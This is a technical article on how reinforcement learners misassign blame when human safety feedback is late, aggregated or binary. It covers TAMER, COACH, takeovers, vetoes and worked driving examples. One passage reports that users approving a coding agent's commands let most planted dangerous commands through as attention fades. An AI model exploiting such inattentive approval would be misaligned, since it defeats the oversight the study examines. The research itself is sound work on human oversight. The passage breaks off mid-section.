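# Credit assignment failures when human feedback is delayed or coarse

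## What human safety signals say and what they leave out

Credit assignment is the problem of working out which of a learning system's earlier actions deserve the praise or blame it receives. Every system that learns from reward and punishment faces this problem. It gets harder when the feedback comes from a person, because people react late, judge long stretches of behaviour at once and often say only yes or no. A wrong guess can do more harm than losing the feedback, because the system may stop doing something harmless and keep doing what alarmed the person.

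### Reinforcement learning under a cost limit

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. The learning system is the agent, and the situation it faces at a given moment is its state, which for a car might be a camera image and a speed. The agent picks an action, the action leads to a new state, and a number, the reward, grades the result. One such decision is a step, and one run from start to finish is an episode. The agent's policy is the rule, usually a neural network, by which it picks an action in each state. Training changes the policy so that the expected return goes up. For an episode $\tau$ of $T$ steps, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) defines the return as

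$$R(\tau)=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)$$

where $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, $r$ is the reward, and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Credit assignment is already a problem with a programmed reward, because a reward at one step may be due entirely to an action many steps earlier. The agent learns which actions mattered by comparing many episodes, which is practical because a programmed reward is available at every step and takes almost no effort to produce. A person grading each action by hand would have to work constantly, would delay training while thinking, and would struggle to keep a numerical scale consistent.

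Safety often enters as a second number. The cost $c(s,a)$ measures how unsafe an action is in a given state. Constrained reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected return among those whose expected total cost stays under a limit $b$:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le b$$

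There can also be several costs with a limit for each, as in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025).

The limit applies to the average cost per episode. Suppose leaving the road has a cost of 1, everything else has a cost of 0, and $b$ is 0.1, with no discounting. A policy that leaves the road once in every ten episodes then satisfies the constraint. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) notes that, for an industrial process with a maximum temperature, the constraint likewise limits the expected cost over many episodes but does not forbid any single overshoot. One response, in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is to convert the remaining budget into a limit on the cost of the next action.

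All of this assumes that somebody can write the cost down. In an example from *TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2025), a car may have to leave its lane to avoid a pothole or an animal. A deviation that is fine at low speed is unacceptable at high speed on a clear road. Time spent outside the lane is easy to measure, but no fixed penalty per second fits both cases. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) adds that a cost covering aggressive lane changes and risky overtakes would have to track every other vehicle and pedestrian, and that people disagree about what counts as unsafe. A person can often recognise bad driving without being able to define it, so the learner has to infer the cost from that person's reactions.

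### Five signals compared

The supervisor is the person who watches the agent and gives feedback. A rating is a good-or-bad signal given during the run, such as a key press. In a takeover, the supervisor takes control and shows what to do instead. In a stop, the supervisor halts the run after the agent has acted but shows no alternative. In a veto, the supervisor rejects a proposed action before the agent carries it out. An episode verdict is a single judgement of a whole episode, often just "safe" or "unsafe".

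*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) draws on 141 papers to classify human feedback by nine dimensions and seven quality criteria. Four of these bear directly on credit assignment: how long a stretch of behaviour the feedback covers, whether it evaluates or instructs, how many values the person can choose from, and how much effort it takes to give.

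| Signal | Identifies the step? | Shows a better action? | Expresses severity? | Human effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | Roughly; reaction time blurs it | No | Only on a scale finer than good or bad | A key press, but constant watching |
| Takeover | Gives the moment of the takeover, often after the mistake | Yes, of uneven quality | No | High: watching, then doing the task |
| Stop | Gives the moment of the halt, after the mistake | No | No | One press, constant watching, often a manual reset |
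| Veto | Yes, the refused action | No, unless the supervisor adds a substitute | No | High: a judgement on every proposal |
| Episode verdict | No | No | Not if it is only safe or unsafe | Low: one judgement per episode |

Takeovers are the most informative safety signal, but they are less informative than they seem. *Q-OIL* (2026) reports on eight people, all familiar with remote control of robots, who supervised a simulated robot on three tasks. They tended to step in when the robot had stalled, so a learner that treated every takeover as a sign of danger would often be wrong. By an estimate of long-run value, the human's action was better than the robot's in only 51.8 to 69.9 percent of corrections, so a learner that copied every correction would copy many bad ones. For these reasons, *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, separates protective withdrawals from demonstrations of how to recover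 the task, and recommends logging both the action the policy proposed and the action the machine executed. Without the proposed action, the log may not show the failure that prompted the takeover.

An emergency stop doesn't provide even an imperfect demonstration of what the agent should have done. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* says that emergency stops are too infrequent and provide too little information to learn a reward from them alone, and recommends them only as a supplement to other feedback.

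Of the five signals, the veto is the most exact about timing. In *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017), a person watched an agent play Atari games and blocked any catastrophic action before it reached the game. A catastrophe is an outcome so bad that even one occurrence is unacceptable. The game received a safe action in place of each blocked one, the agent received a penalty, and every action, blocked or not, became a training example for a classifier that later took over the blocking. The human had specified the safe action in advance, so it served as a fallback and taught the agent little about good play.

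That precision takes a lot of human time. In the game Pong, the person needed 0.8 seconds per observation and saw about 166 observations for each catastrophic one, so collecting 120 labelled catastrophes took roughly four hours. If the agent had attempted a catastrophe only once in 100,000 observations, collecting the same number would have taken 110 days.

People also pay less attention as they review more actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users who must approve a programming agent's commands one at a time approve 97 percent of them. Most commands are harmless, so this rate alone proves little. But in a study with 1,053 paid testers, in which a clearly dangerous command replaced one request per session, only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50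 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, which may have made them careless, and Anthropic was arguing for an automated check. Even so, a learner that treated every approved action as safe would have mislabelled most of the dangerous commands.

A veto can also come too late, however attentive the supervisor is. Saunders and colleagues call a catastrophe "locally avoidable" if a change of course just before it would prevent it. Losing a point in Pong often isn't locally avoidable, because the decisive error came hundreds of frames earlier. A supervisor who blocks an action at the last moment correctly marks that action as bad, but doesn't mark the earlier action that left only bad options. The experiments included only locally avoidable catastrophes, so their successes don't show whether vetoes can prevent other kinds.

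### Delay, aggregation and reduction to one bit

A delayed signal arrives after the agent has taken further actions. The delay comes partly from human reaction time and partly from the time it takes for a mistake to become visible. Its effect on learning depends on how many steps the agent takes before the signal arrives. A delay of 0.8 seconds spans eight steps at ten decisions a second, but less than one step at one decision a second. Some learning algorithms compensate by spreading a late rating over earlier steps according to how long people usually take to react.

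Aggregation means that one signal covers many steps. Low and colleagues show how little a verdict then reveals about timing: if a run was still acceptable at step 20 and no longer acceptable at step 40, the violation happened somewhere from step 21 to step 40, and nothing in the two labels narrows it further. What the label means for a single step depends on the rule behind it. Chirra and colleagues ask the evaluator to call a segment, a stretch of consecutive steps that receives one judgement, unsafe if any state in it is unsafe. If $c_t$ is 1 for an unsafe step and 0 for a safe one, a segment from step $i$ to step $j$ gets the label

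$$y^{\text{safe}}=\prod_{t=i}^{j}(1-c_t)$$

so that "safe" clears every step at once, while "unsafe" says only that at least one of them was bad. Low and colleagues work with a looser rule, under which a run is unacceptable once its accumulated harm passes some unknown tolerance. "Safe" then clears no individual step, because a few small offences may have stayed below the tolerance.

*Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs* (2026), on robots that act from camera images and spoken or written instructions, considers a learner that credits an episode's outcome equally to every step, even when a human took over partway through. This learner reinforces the mistakes that made the takeover necessary if the episode succeeds, and penalises the human's corrections if it fails.

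A one-bit safety signal does not record the size or kind of harm. A supervisor who presses stop because of a scraped kerb produces the same record as one who presses it because of a pedestrian, and a thousand stops for kerbs may obscure the one for a pedestrian. Chirra and colleagues have a good reason to prefer binary labels, which people find more natural than numbers and give more consistently. Silence is also a coarse signal. Metz and colleagues note that a learner can read it as tacit agreement, although it may equally mean that nobody was looking.

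### A vehicle stopped at step 108

In a hypothetical example, a vehicle makes 10 decisions a second during a one-minute episode of 600 steps. At step 100 it steers toward the verge. At step 103 it starts braking, which is the right response to its new position. At step 108 the supervisor presses stop. The true cost, which the learner doesn't observe, is 1 for the steering at step 100 and 0 for every other action.

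Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018) used a similar set-up in *Learning to Drive in a Day*. They taught a small electric car to follow a lane on a 250-metre stretch of road, again at ten decisions a second. The reward was the distance covered before the safety driver took control, which ended the episode. The learner did not use the driver's steering, so the takeover worked as a stop. The driver could also discard an episode that ended for a reason other than bad driving, such as another car needing the road. Otherwise, the interruption would have counted as a fault. Kendall and colleagues noted that such a reward might lead the car to avoid difficult manoeuvres, such as right turns in Britain, instead of mastering them.

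A learner that assigns blame to the latest action penalises the braking. If this happens often enough, the vehicle still steers toward the verge but brakes less once it gets there, so the feedback makes it more dangerous. Real systems have used similar rules. In *Prioritized Experience-based Reinforcement Learning with Human Guidance for Autonomous Driving*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2021) penalise only the time step at which the human intervenes. Their learner also imitates what the human does next, which may soften the error. Spreading the blame evenly over the 108 steps before the halt is hardly better, because the steering gets less than 1 percent of it and the six braking steps together get more than 5 percent.

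Now suppose the supervisor lets the vehicle carry on to the end and then calls the episode unsafe. The verdict applies to all 600 steps, including the 99 before the steering and the 500 after it. There are $2^{600}$ ways to label the steps as safe or unsafe, and under the rule of Chirra and colleagues this verdict excludes only the one in which every step is safe. Even a learner that knew a single step was at fault would need about 9.2 bits ($\log_2 600$) to identify it, and a yes-or-no verdict supplies at most one bit. More episodes help only if they separate the steering from the braking. If the vehicle brakes mainly after steering badly, both actions appear in the same unsafe episodes, and Chirra and colleagues prove that their estimator marks a safe action as unsafe whenever it occurs more often in unsafe segments than in safe ones.

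A veto at step 100 would identify the wrong action, but the supervisor would have a tenth of a second to give it. Saunders and colleagues measured 0.8 seconds per observation. At that rate, checking all 600 proposals from one minute of driving would take eight minutes.

Neither the stop nor the verdict shows how to steer. If a learner somehow traced the blame to step 100, it would learn that turning toward the verge was bad, but it would still have to find out by trial whether to hold its course, turn the other way or slow down. A takeover at step 108 would supply an action, but that action would suit a vehicle already braking beside the verge, and the right action at step 100 may be quite different.

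## Crediting earlier actions for a late rating

Before training an agent on late ratings, developers have to measure the supervisor's typical delay, convert it into steps, choose a rule for dividing the rating among those steps, and check how much worse the result gets if the measured delay is wrong. The best-known methods were developed between 2009 and 2019 for video games and small robots, but current work still handles delay in much the same way.

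### From reaction time to steps

The usual estimates of the delay are based on laboratory studies of reaction times. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) relied on a 1984 analysis by the psychologist William Hockley, who timed people as they searched a display for a target. Knox and Stone concluded from those times that nobody can respond to an action within 0.2 seconds. Hockley also found that adding items to the display shifted the whole distribution of response times later, while adding items to a memory search mostly lengthened its slow tail. A supervisor's delay probably also grows with the number of things in view, so that it is longer at a busy junction than on an empty road.

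*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) gives a typical delay of 0.2 to 0.8 seconds for ratings of a learning agent, a range taken from Knox's doctoral thesis. This is a reasonable starting point for simple tasks. A supervisor who has to decide whether a manoeuvre was unsafe needs more time than someone spotting a target, and one who waits to see whether the agent recovers needs even longer. It is safer to measure the actual supervisor's delay by playing back recordings in which the time of each mistake is known and timing the key presses, keeping the whole distribution as well as the average.

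The robot can also add a delay. In *Training a Robot via Human Feedback* (2013), Knox, Stone and Breazeal taught a wheeled robot called Nexi to approach or avoid an object that the trainer moved. Nexi needed time to accelerate after each change of action, so the trainer could still be watching the old movement when the software had started the next step. A rating then went to the wrong action even if the trainer's reaction time was modelled perfectly. They fixed this by lengthening the steps to 2.5 seconds for turns and 1.5 seconds for other actions, which kept each action visible long enough to be rated. They also had Nexi repeat its previous action when two actions looked equally good, since fewer changes meant fewer ambiguous ratings. Only the first author trained the robot, so the study is better evidence that the problem exists than that these durations suit other people.

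Dividing the delay in seconds by the length of a step gives the delay in steps. MacGlashan and colleagues used their algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), to control a small robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds, and they set the delay to 6 steps, or 0.2 seconds. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (Arumugam, Lee and colleagues, 2019) extended the method to neural networks that learn from raw images. This version, Deep COACH, ran in Minecraft with a delay of one step, which lasted just over a second.

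| System | Length of a step | Assumed delay | Delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car, a driving game (Knox and Stone) | about 0.15 s | 0.2 to 0.6 s | 1.3 to 4 |
| Nexi (Knox and colleagues) | 1.5 or 2.5 s | 0.2 to 0.8 s | less than 1 |
| COACH's robot (MacGlashan and colleagues) | 0.033 s | 0.2 s | 6 |
| Deep COACH in Minecraft (Arumugam and colleagues) | just over 1 s | just over 1 s | 1 |

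So the single step in Minecraft represents a delay about five times as long as COACH's six steps. Copying the number of steps from one system to the other would credit the wrong actions, because six steps in Minecraft last more than six seconds and one step of COACH's robot is over before anybody can react. Arumugam and colleagues therefore treat the delay as a setting that has to fit both the trainer and the task.

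Long time steps can eliminate the problem. Knox and Stone found that people can rate individual actions when they are several seconds apart, but not when there are several per second. They didn't determine where between those rates it stops being possible. Trainers can sometimes slow the agent down in simulation, although this may change the task, but they can't do so with a helicopter in flight.

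### TAMER's delay density

Knox and Stone's method, TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), learns a model $\hat H(s,a)$ that predicts the rating a person would give to action $a$ in state $s$. The agent picks the action with the highest predicted rating and uses no programmed reward. The method assumes that the trainer weighs an action's long-term consequences before rating it, so the learner needs to search only the last second or so for the action that earned the rating. This leaves the hardest part of credit assignment to the trainer. A trainer who doesn't foresee where an action leads will rate it wrongly, and modeling reaction time doesn't correct that error.

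Within that last second, TAMER uses a delay density, a probability distribution over the time between an action and the human reaction to it. Suppose a rating arrives at time $T$, and step $k$ runs from $t_k$ to $t_{k+1}$. Let $D$ be the unknown delay and $f$ its density. The event that provoked the rating happened at $T-D$, which falls within step $k$ exactly when $D$ lies between $T-t_{k+1}$ and $T-t_k$. The credit for step $k$ is the probability of that:

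$$c_k=P\big(T-t_{k+1}\le D\le T-t_k\big)=\int_{T-t_{k+1}}^{T-t_k} f(x)\,dx$$

Each step begins where the previous one ends, so the credits add up to 1 if the learner's record goes back at least as far as the longest plausible delay.

The derivation assumes that each rating has exactly one target. Knox and Stone accept that this is sometimes false but expect it to do little harm, because the credit is spread over neighbouring steps. The derivation also uses only timing. A fuller calculation would multiply each integral by the probability that the action in that step would provoke such a rating. TAMER leaves this probability out, so a sudden swerve gets no more credit than uneventful driving when the two delays are equally likely.

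Knox and Stone illustrate the rule using a gamma distribution (shape 2, scale 0.28 seconds) as the delay density, which peaks at 0.28 seconds and then tails off. In their Mountain Car experiment, where a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, they used a uniform density from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds. Nineteen people trained agents this way. On average the agents did better over the first five episodes than a conventional reinforcement learner tuned for performance over twenty, and about equally well after that. The experiment shows that the whole system works with 0.15-second steps, but not how much the density helped, because Knox and Stone didn't run TAMER without it on Mountain Car.

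The credits can enter the learning rule in several ways. Poole and Lee (2021), in *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback*, review two versions of TAMER. The individual version handles one rating $H$ at a time and compares it with a weighted sum of predictions:

$$\delta = H-\sum_k c_k\,\hat H(s_k,a_k)$$

The learner then adjusts $\hat H$ to reduce the error $\delta$. The rating is attributed jointly to all the steps in the window, so if one step accounts for all of it, none is left to attribute to the others.

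The aggregate version goes step by step. It collects every rating that might refer to step $k$, weights each by its credit, and uses the total as that step's training label:

$$\delta_k=\Big(\sum_j c_{k,j}H_j\Big)-\hat H(s_k,a_k)$$

Here $H_j$ is the $j$-th rating and $c_{k,j}$ is the credit step $k$ receives for it. Several quick presses add up to a stronger label, so a person with only two keys can still give stronger or weaker feedback. Nexi learned from this version.

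Deep TAMER, a neural-network successor from 2018, uses a third rule. It trains the network to predict the entire rating at every step in the window and uses the credit only to weight each step's squared error, so it minimises $\sum_k c_k\,[H-\hat H(s_k,a_k)]^2$. *Algorithm Example*, the documentation for the human-guided learning platform CREW, also includes Deep TAMER and its mapping of each rating to a window of steps.

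How well one density fits many people is an open question. In the largest study of TAMER, *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues, 2020), 561 visitors to an Amsterdam science museum, aged 6 to 72, trained an agent to play a version of Super Mario. Li and colleagues, too, trace the density to Hockley's visual-search work. A six-year-old and a seventy-year-old are unlikely to press a key equally fast, but the study was about facial expressions and competition between trainers and didn't test how much that difference matters. Poole and Lee describe the choice of density as largely unexplored.

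### Blame for the braking

The vehicle from the earlier example makes ten decisions a second, steers toward the verge at step 100 and starts braking at step 103. This time the supervisor presses a "bad" key, worth −1, as step 108 begins, and the vehicle drives on. We assume the delay is uniformly distributed between 0.2 and 1.0 seconds.

The rating arrives at 10.8 seconds, so its target lies between 9.8 and 10.6 seconds, which covers steps 98 to 105. Each step covers 0.1 of those 0.8 seconds, so its credit is $0.1/0.8=0.125$. The swerve at step 100 receives an eighth of the blame, and the braking at steps 103 to 105 receives three eighths. The other half goes to four steps of ordinary driving. Although the density covers the true delay of 0.8 seconds, the braking gets three times as much blame as the swerve.

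One would hope that repetition sorts this out. Suppose the same thing happens in every episode: a swerve, braking three steps later, and a bad rating 0.8 seconds after the swerve. Suppose also that the learner predicts 0 for ordinary driving and keeps doing so because of ratings elsewhere. If $x$ is the predicted rating for the swerve and $y$ the predicted rating for braking, the individual version has to satisfy

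$$0.125x+0.375y=-1$$

That is one equation with two unknowns, so infinitely many pairs fit equally well. The true answer, $x=-8$ and $y=0$, assigns all the blame to the swerve. Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes each number in proportion to its credit, so from a start at zero it reaches $x=-0.8$ and $y=-2.4$. The error there is zero, so even the thousandth episode doesn't change the estimates, and braking keeps a penalty three times as large as swerving's.

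To separate the two, the learner needs episodes in which the neighbouring actions differ. If the vehicle sometimes swerves without braking and gets the same bad rating, those episodes add a second equation, $0.125x=-1$, so $x$ must be −8 and the value of braking must be 0. The value of $x$ is eight times the actual rating because the swerve received only an eighth of the credit. This scaling doesn't affect an agent that only compares actions. Variation in how quickly the supervisor responds also helps. A press at step 104 would cover steps 94 to 101, which include the swerve but no braking.

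The aggregate version is harder to correct. Each braking step in the window gets a label of −0.125, the same as the swerve, and swerves without braking don't change the labels braking has received. Those labels average out only if the vehicle also brakes at other times and gets good ratings for it. Deep TAMER's rule has the same weakness, since its predictions for braking and swerving both settle at −1. Leaving good braking unrated doesn't help, because Knox and Stone skip the update when there is no rating.

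The ratings are still useful, because in all three versions the swerve ends up with a lower prediction than ordinary driving, so the agent will swerve less. But the agent has also learned that braking near the verge is bad, so it may fail to brake when something else, such as a gust of wind, pushes it that way. Good ratings for braking at a red light help only if the model generalises from red lights to the verge. A more direct remedy is to start some episodes with the vehicle already beside the verge, so that the supervisor can praise the braking with no swerve in the window.

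### COACH and ratings that depend on the policy

COACH replaces the density with a fixed shift. A rating that arrives at step $t$ applies to step $t-d$, where $d$ is the assumed delay. Since delays vary, and since a person may want to rate a whole manoeuvre, COACH also lets the rating reach further back through an eligibility trace, a running record of recent actions in which older entries fade. If $\pi_\theta$ is the policy with parameters $\theta$, the trace $e$ and the parameters change at each step as follows:

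$$e\leftarrow\lambda e+\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_{t-d}\mid s_{t-d}),\qquad \theta\leftarrow\theta+\alpha f e$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ is the direction in parameter space that makes the action more likely. The rating is $f$, $\alpha$ sets the size of the update, and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly old actions fade from the trace. A good rating makes the actions in the trace more likely, and a bad one makes them less likely. Without a rating, the policy stays the same.

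MacGlashan and colleagues kept two traces. For ordinary ratings of +1 and −1, they set $\lambda$ to 0.95, so at 33 milliseconds per step an action's weight halves about every 0.45 seconds. For a strong reward of +4, they set it to 0.9999, so the weight takes almost four minutes to halve. Each of their five behaviours took less than two minutes to train, so the strong reward credited nearly the whole lesson. That suited a trainer who had used a pink ball to lead the robot to a target and wanted to reinforce the entire journey. A bad rating with the same $\lambda$ would have punished almost everything the robot had done.

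The two methods also differ in what they take a rating to mean. TAMER treats it as a fixed property of the action and the state. MacGlashan and colleagues argue that people rate an action against what the agent usually does, and they model the rating as the advantage

$$A^\pi(s,a)=Q^\pi(s,a)-V^\pi(s)$$

where $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ and then following policy $\pi$, and $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from following $\pi$ straight away. Suppose that beside the verge it is worth 0 to carry on, 6 to brake hard and 10 to steer gently back. For an agent that nearly always carries on, $V^\pi$ is about 0 and braking has an advantage of +6. After the agent has learned to steer back, $V^\pi$ is about 10 and the same braking has an advantage of −4. The supervisor praises it early in training and punishes it later without any inconsistency. The formula also predicts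 that praise will dry up, because the advantage of an action approaches 0 once the agent always takes it.

To test whether people behave like this, MacGlashan and colleagues had online workers train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square without crossing green ones. The workers rated every move on a slider from −50 to 50. For two episodes the dog behaved badly, acceptably or well, depending on the group. In the third episode every dog followed the acceptable route, which avoided the green squares but wasn't the shortest. The first move of that route got an average rating of +9.8 from workers who had seen a bad dog, −18.3 from those who had seen an acceptable one and −10.8 from those who had seen a good one. The first group differed significantly from the other two, which didn't differ significantly from each other. This is good evidence that the sign of a rating depends on earlier behaviour.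 It doesn't establish that people follow the advantage formula closely, because if they did, the acceptable dog should have scored about zero for repeating its earlier behaviour.

A learner that stores ratings can also misplace blame when a trainer praises an action early on and punishes it later. TAMER would treat the two ratings as noisy measurements of one number and settle somewhere between them. Ratings of varying strength cause errors too. MacGlashan and colleagues trained a robot with TAMER to stay still near a ball, using many rapid rewards that added up to a strong label, and to move forward when it saw only a cylinder. Shown both objects, it correctly stayed still. They then gave it one ordinary reward for staying, and it drove forward, because the small reward had lowered the prediction for staying below the prediction for moving. A supervisor using TAMER could therefore weaken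 a safety-critical behaviour by praising it mildly. In COACH, any reward for staying strengthens that behaviour.

COACH also learned all five behaviours, whereas TAMER learned only the three that didn't have to be built up from parts. However, the trainer was a co-author who knew which teaching strategies COACH was designed for.

Deep COACH adapts the idea to neural networks, which learn better when they can reuse old data. It stores each rating with the window of steps leading up to it, and computes a trace over that window whenever it draws it again. By then the policy has changed, so Arumugam and colleagues multiply each step's contribution by the probability of its action under the current policy divided by its probability when the action was taken. This corrects for the action having become more or less common, but not for the rating itself, which still expresses what the supervisor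 thought of the action compared with the earlier policy. If people rate as the dog experiment suggests, old ratings become outdated, and a trainer should limit how long the learner reuses them.

### When the delay estimate is wrong

The vehicle example shows how much the credit each action gets depends on the delay estimate. In the table below, the true delay is always 0.8 seconds and only the assumed density changes. The first two densities come from Mountain Car and Nexi, and the last from Deep TAMER.

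| Assumed delay (uniform) | Steps that share the blame | Share of the swerve | Share of the braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 0.6 s | 102 to 105 | 0% | 75% |
| 0.2 to 0.8 s | 100 to 105 | 17% | 50% |
| 0.2 to 1.0 s | 98 to 105 | 12.5% | 37.5% |
| 0.28 to 4 s | 68 to 105 | 2.7% | 5.9% |

With the narrowest density, the learner never assigns any of the rating to the swerve, however often the supervisor rates it. A wider density includes the swerve but spreads each rating over more actions, so the learner needs more ratings and more varied episodes to identify the swerve as the cause. Leaving the swerve out is the worse mistake, because no amount of data corrects it.

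COACH's fixed shift cuts off blame more abruptly because the trace reaches only backward. If $d$ is 9 steps in this example, blame starts at step 99 and the swerve gets none. If $d$ is 2, blame starts at step 106. With a trace that fades as fast in real time as COACH's, the swerve gets about 6 percent of the total and the braking 46 percent. A shift that is somewhat too short still assigns some blame to the step that prompted the rating. This is a reason to set the shift toward the lower end of the measured delays and let the trace cover the rest.

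The few experiments on human data point the same way. Poole and Lee report that Deep TAMER, tested on the Atari game Bowling, did well with the uniform density from 0.28 to 4 seconds and far worse with the gamma density that Knox and Stone had used as an illustration. The gamma density puts less than 1 percent of its probability on delays over two seconds, while the uniform density puts more than half there. In Bowling the ball takes a while to reach the pins, so people may well have waited to see the result of a throw before rating it. The two densities differ in shape as well as width, so it is hard to say which difference mattered.

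The more recent *Feedback Manipulation Regularization* (2026), which adds human feedback to learning from stored demonstrations, found little effect when it compared three credit windows on a navigation task. Success rates were 69 percent with a window of 300 milliseconds, 71 percent with 600 and 76 percent with 1,000. With only five training runs per setting and standard deviations of about 45 percentage points, these results don't show whether the widest window is better.

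Simulated supervisors allow a cleaner test because the experimenter knows the true delay. *DQN-TAMER* (Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2018) used a simulated observer that rated each move in an 8-by-8 maze as good if it brought the agent closer to the goal and bad otherwise. The rating came immediately with probability 0.3, one step late with probability 0.6 and two steps late with probability 0.1. The observer could also fail to respond, or leave permanently after 30 episodes.

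Their agent combines two separately trained networks. One is a deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates each action's long-run value $\hat Q$ from the programmed reward, and the other is Deep TAMER's model $\hat H$ of the ratings. The agent picks the action that maximises

$$\alpha_q\hat Q(s,a)+\alpha_h\hat H(s,a)$$

Both weights start at 1, and $\alpha_h$ is multiplied by 0.9999 at every step, so the ratings guide early exploration and the programmed reward dominates later. The decay also limits the damage from misplaced credit, since errors in $\hat H$ eventually stop mattering. In a safety application, the decay would be a drawback if the ratings carry information about hazards that the programmed reward lacks.

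Arakawa and colleagues tested a learner that ignored delay, adding each rating to the reward of the step at which it arrived. Without delay, this learner beat a plain DQN that received no ratings. With delay, it did about as well as the plain DQN, so a lag of at most two steps erased the benefit of the feedback. Arakawa and colleagues describe the effect of ignoring delay as potentially negative overall, but the maze results show no net harm.

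DQN-TAMER was deliberately given the wrong delay density, which assigned a probability of one third each to delays of zero, one and two steps. It still did best of the four methods compared, averaged over 30 runs. This result is encouraging only about small errors, because the assumed density covered exactly the right range and its average delay was 1 step, against a true average of 0.8. The experiment didn't include the same agent with the correct density, so we don't know how much the error hurt performance. DQN-TAMER also had an advantage unrelated to delay, since it learned from a programmed reward as well as from ratings, while Deep TAMER had only the ratings and did poorly when they were rare.

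Before relying on a real supervisor's ratings, it makes sense to train the learner under several assumed delays, including one shorter and one longer than the measured delay, and compare which actions it learns to avoid. If braking looks safe under one assumed delay and dangerous under another, the data aren't yet sufficient to tell which is right, and more varied episodes are needed. Adding an artificial delay of known length gives a stricter test.

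### Feedback about a known action that arrives after an update

Some feedback comes late but has a clear target. For example, when a language model writes a program that waits in a queue for human review, the reviewer's score comes back with the program's identifier, so no delay density is needed to match them. But the learner has updated its policy several times in the meantime. A program that was common when the model wrote it may now be rare, so an update that treats it as fresh changes the policy by the wrong amount. Pausing training until every score arrives avoids this problem but wastes time.

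In *Retroactive Advantage Correction* (2026), Raj proposed a way to keep training in the meantime. The learner puts each unfinished judgement in a queue. When the score arrives, the method weights it by its age and adds it to the advantage used in the next update, as a correction whose size is capped so that a single old answer can't cause a large change. Raj proves that the remaining bias is proportional to how far the sum of the age weights falls short of 1, and that the bias is zero on average when they sum to 1.

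On a small decision problem with a known exact solution, the method reduced the policy's bias by a factor of up to 47.9. It did better than waiting for the slow scores and took less time. Raj also ran three checks with 7-billion-parameter language models. The checks confirmed that the underlying algebra holds on real reward data, which is a much weaker result than showing that a model trained this way behaves better.

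The method can't help with the vehicle's late key press, because it works only if the scored action is known. An interface that lets the supervisor scroll back through a recording and mark the moment that looked wrong can identify that action. The rating then no longer depends on reaction time, and the learner has to correct only for the updates made since that moment. Marking the moment takes longer than pressing a key, and the mark's accuracy depends on how well the supervisor can judge where the mistake began.

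## Finding the mistake behind a late takeover

A delay density measured from key presses accounts for reaction time but not for a supervisor who sees a mistake and decides to wait. A takeover can therefore come much longer after the mistake than a rating would. The learner has to search an intervention window, the steps before a takeover or stop that may have caused it. A longer window is more likely to include the mistake, but it also includes more harmless steps.

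### Why supervisors wait

*Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) describes several causes of delay. Some errors are too small to notice until they add up, as when a vehicle drifts a few centimetres at every step. A supervisor who notices the drift may wait to see whether the agent corrects it. Supervisors also pay less attention as the agent improves, because they come to trust it to recover. In the paper's simulated driving experiments, the supervisor sometimes didn't react in time, waited for a recovery, or took control too late to prevent a crash. Because attention falls as the agent improves, the delay probably grows during training, and a delay measured on the first day may be an underestimate by the last.

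The finding in *Q-OIL* that people tend to step in when a robot has stalled rests on 24 training runs with about 200,000 recorded steps. For each task, a separately trained reference policy supplied estimates of long-run value: $V^*(s)$ for a state and $Q^*(s,a)$ for an action. If people responded to the current action alone, that action should have looked worse at takeovers than at other moments. In fact its value relative to the best available action was nearly the same in both cases. The difference lay in the progress over the previous $k$ steps,

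$$V^*(s_t)-V^*(s_{t-k})$$

which was lower before takeovers for every participant and every task.

To test this pattern, *Q-OIL* used a simple model that predicts a takeover with one probability when progress is below a threshold and another otherwise. It used a single setting for all participants and tasks, chosen by searching over values of $k$ from 1 to 32 steps. On held-out data, stalled progress predicted takeovers better than the current action did, but still weakly. The model predicted 61 percent of the takeovers that occurred, against 45 percent for a model based on the current action. Only 17.5 percent of the takeovers it predicted happened, compared with 11.4 percent for the current-action model and 8.4 percent for random guessing at the human takeover rate.

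The study's protocol may have strengthened the pattern, because participants were there to step in when the robot was failing or making too little progress. The tasks also involved a robot arm picking up and placing objects, where stalling wastes time but rarely hurts anybody. *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* (2020) had made a similar observation about robot arms. Its learning method relies on people taking over when the robot has trouble entering a bottleneck, a difficult stage of the task, and handing control back once the robot is through. People supervising vehicles may respond more to danger than to lost time.

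### What the correction alone teaches

When it is unclear which of the agent's actions led to a takeover, the simplest approach is to blame none of them. In *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018), the agent drives until the supervisor judges its state unsafe. The supervisor then steers back to safety and returns control. The policy learns to copy only the supervisor's actions during these recoveries and some initial demonstrations.

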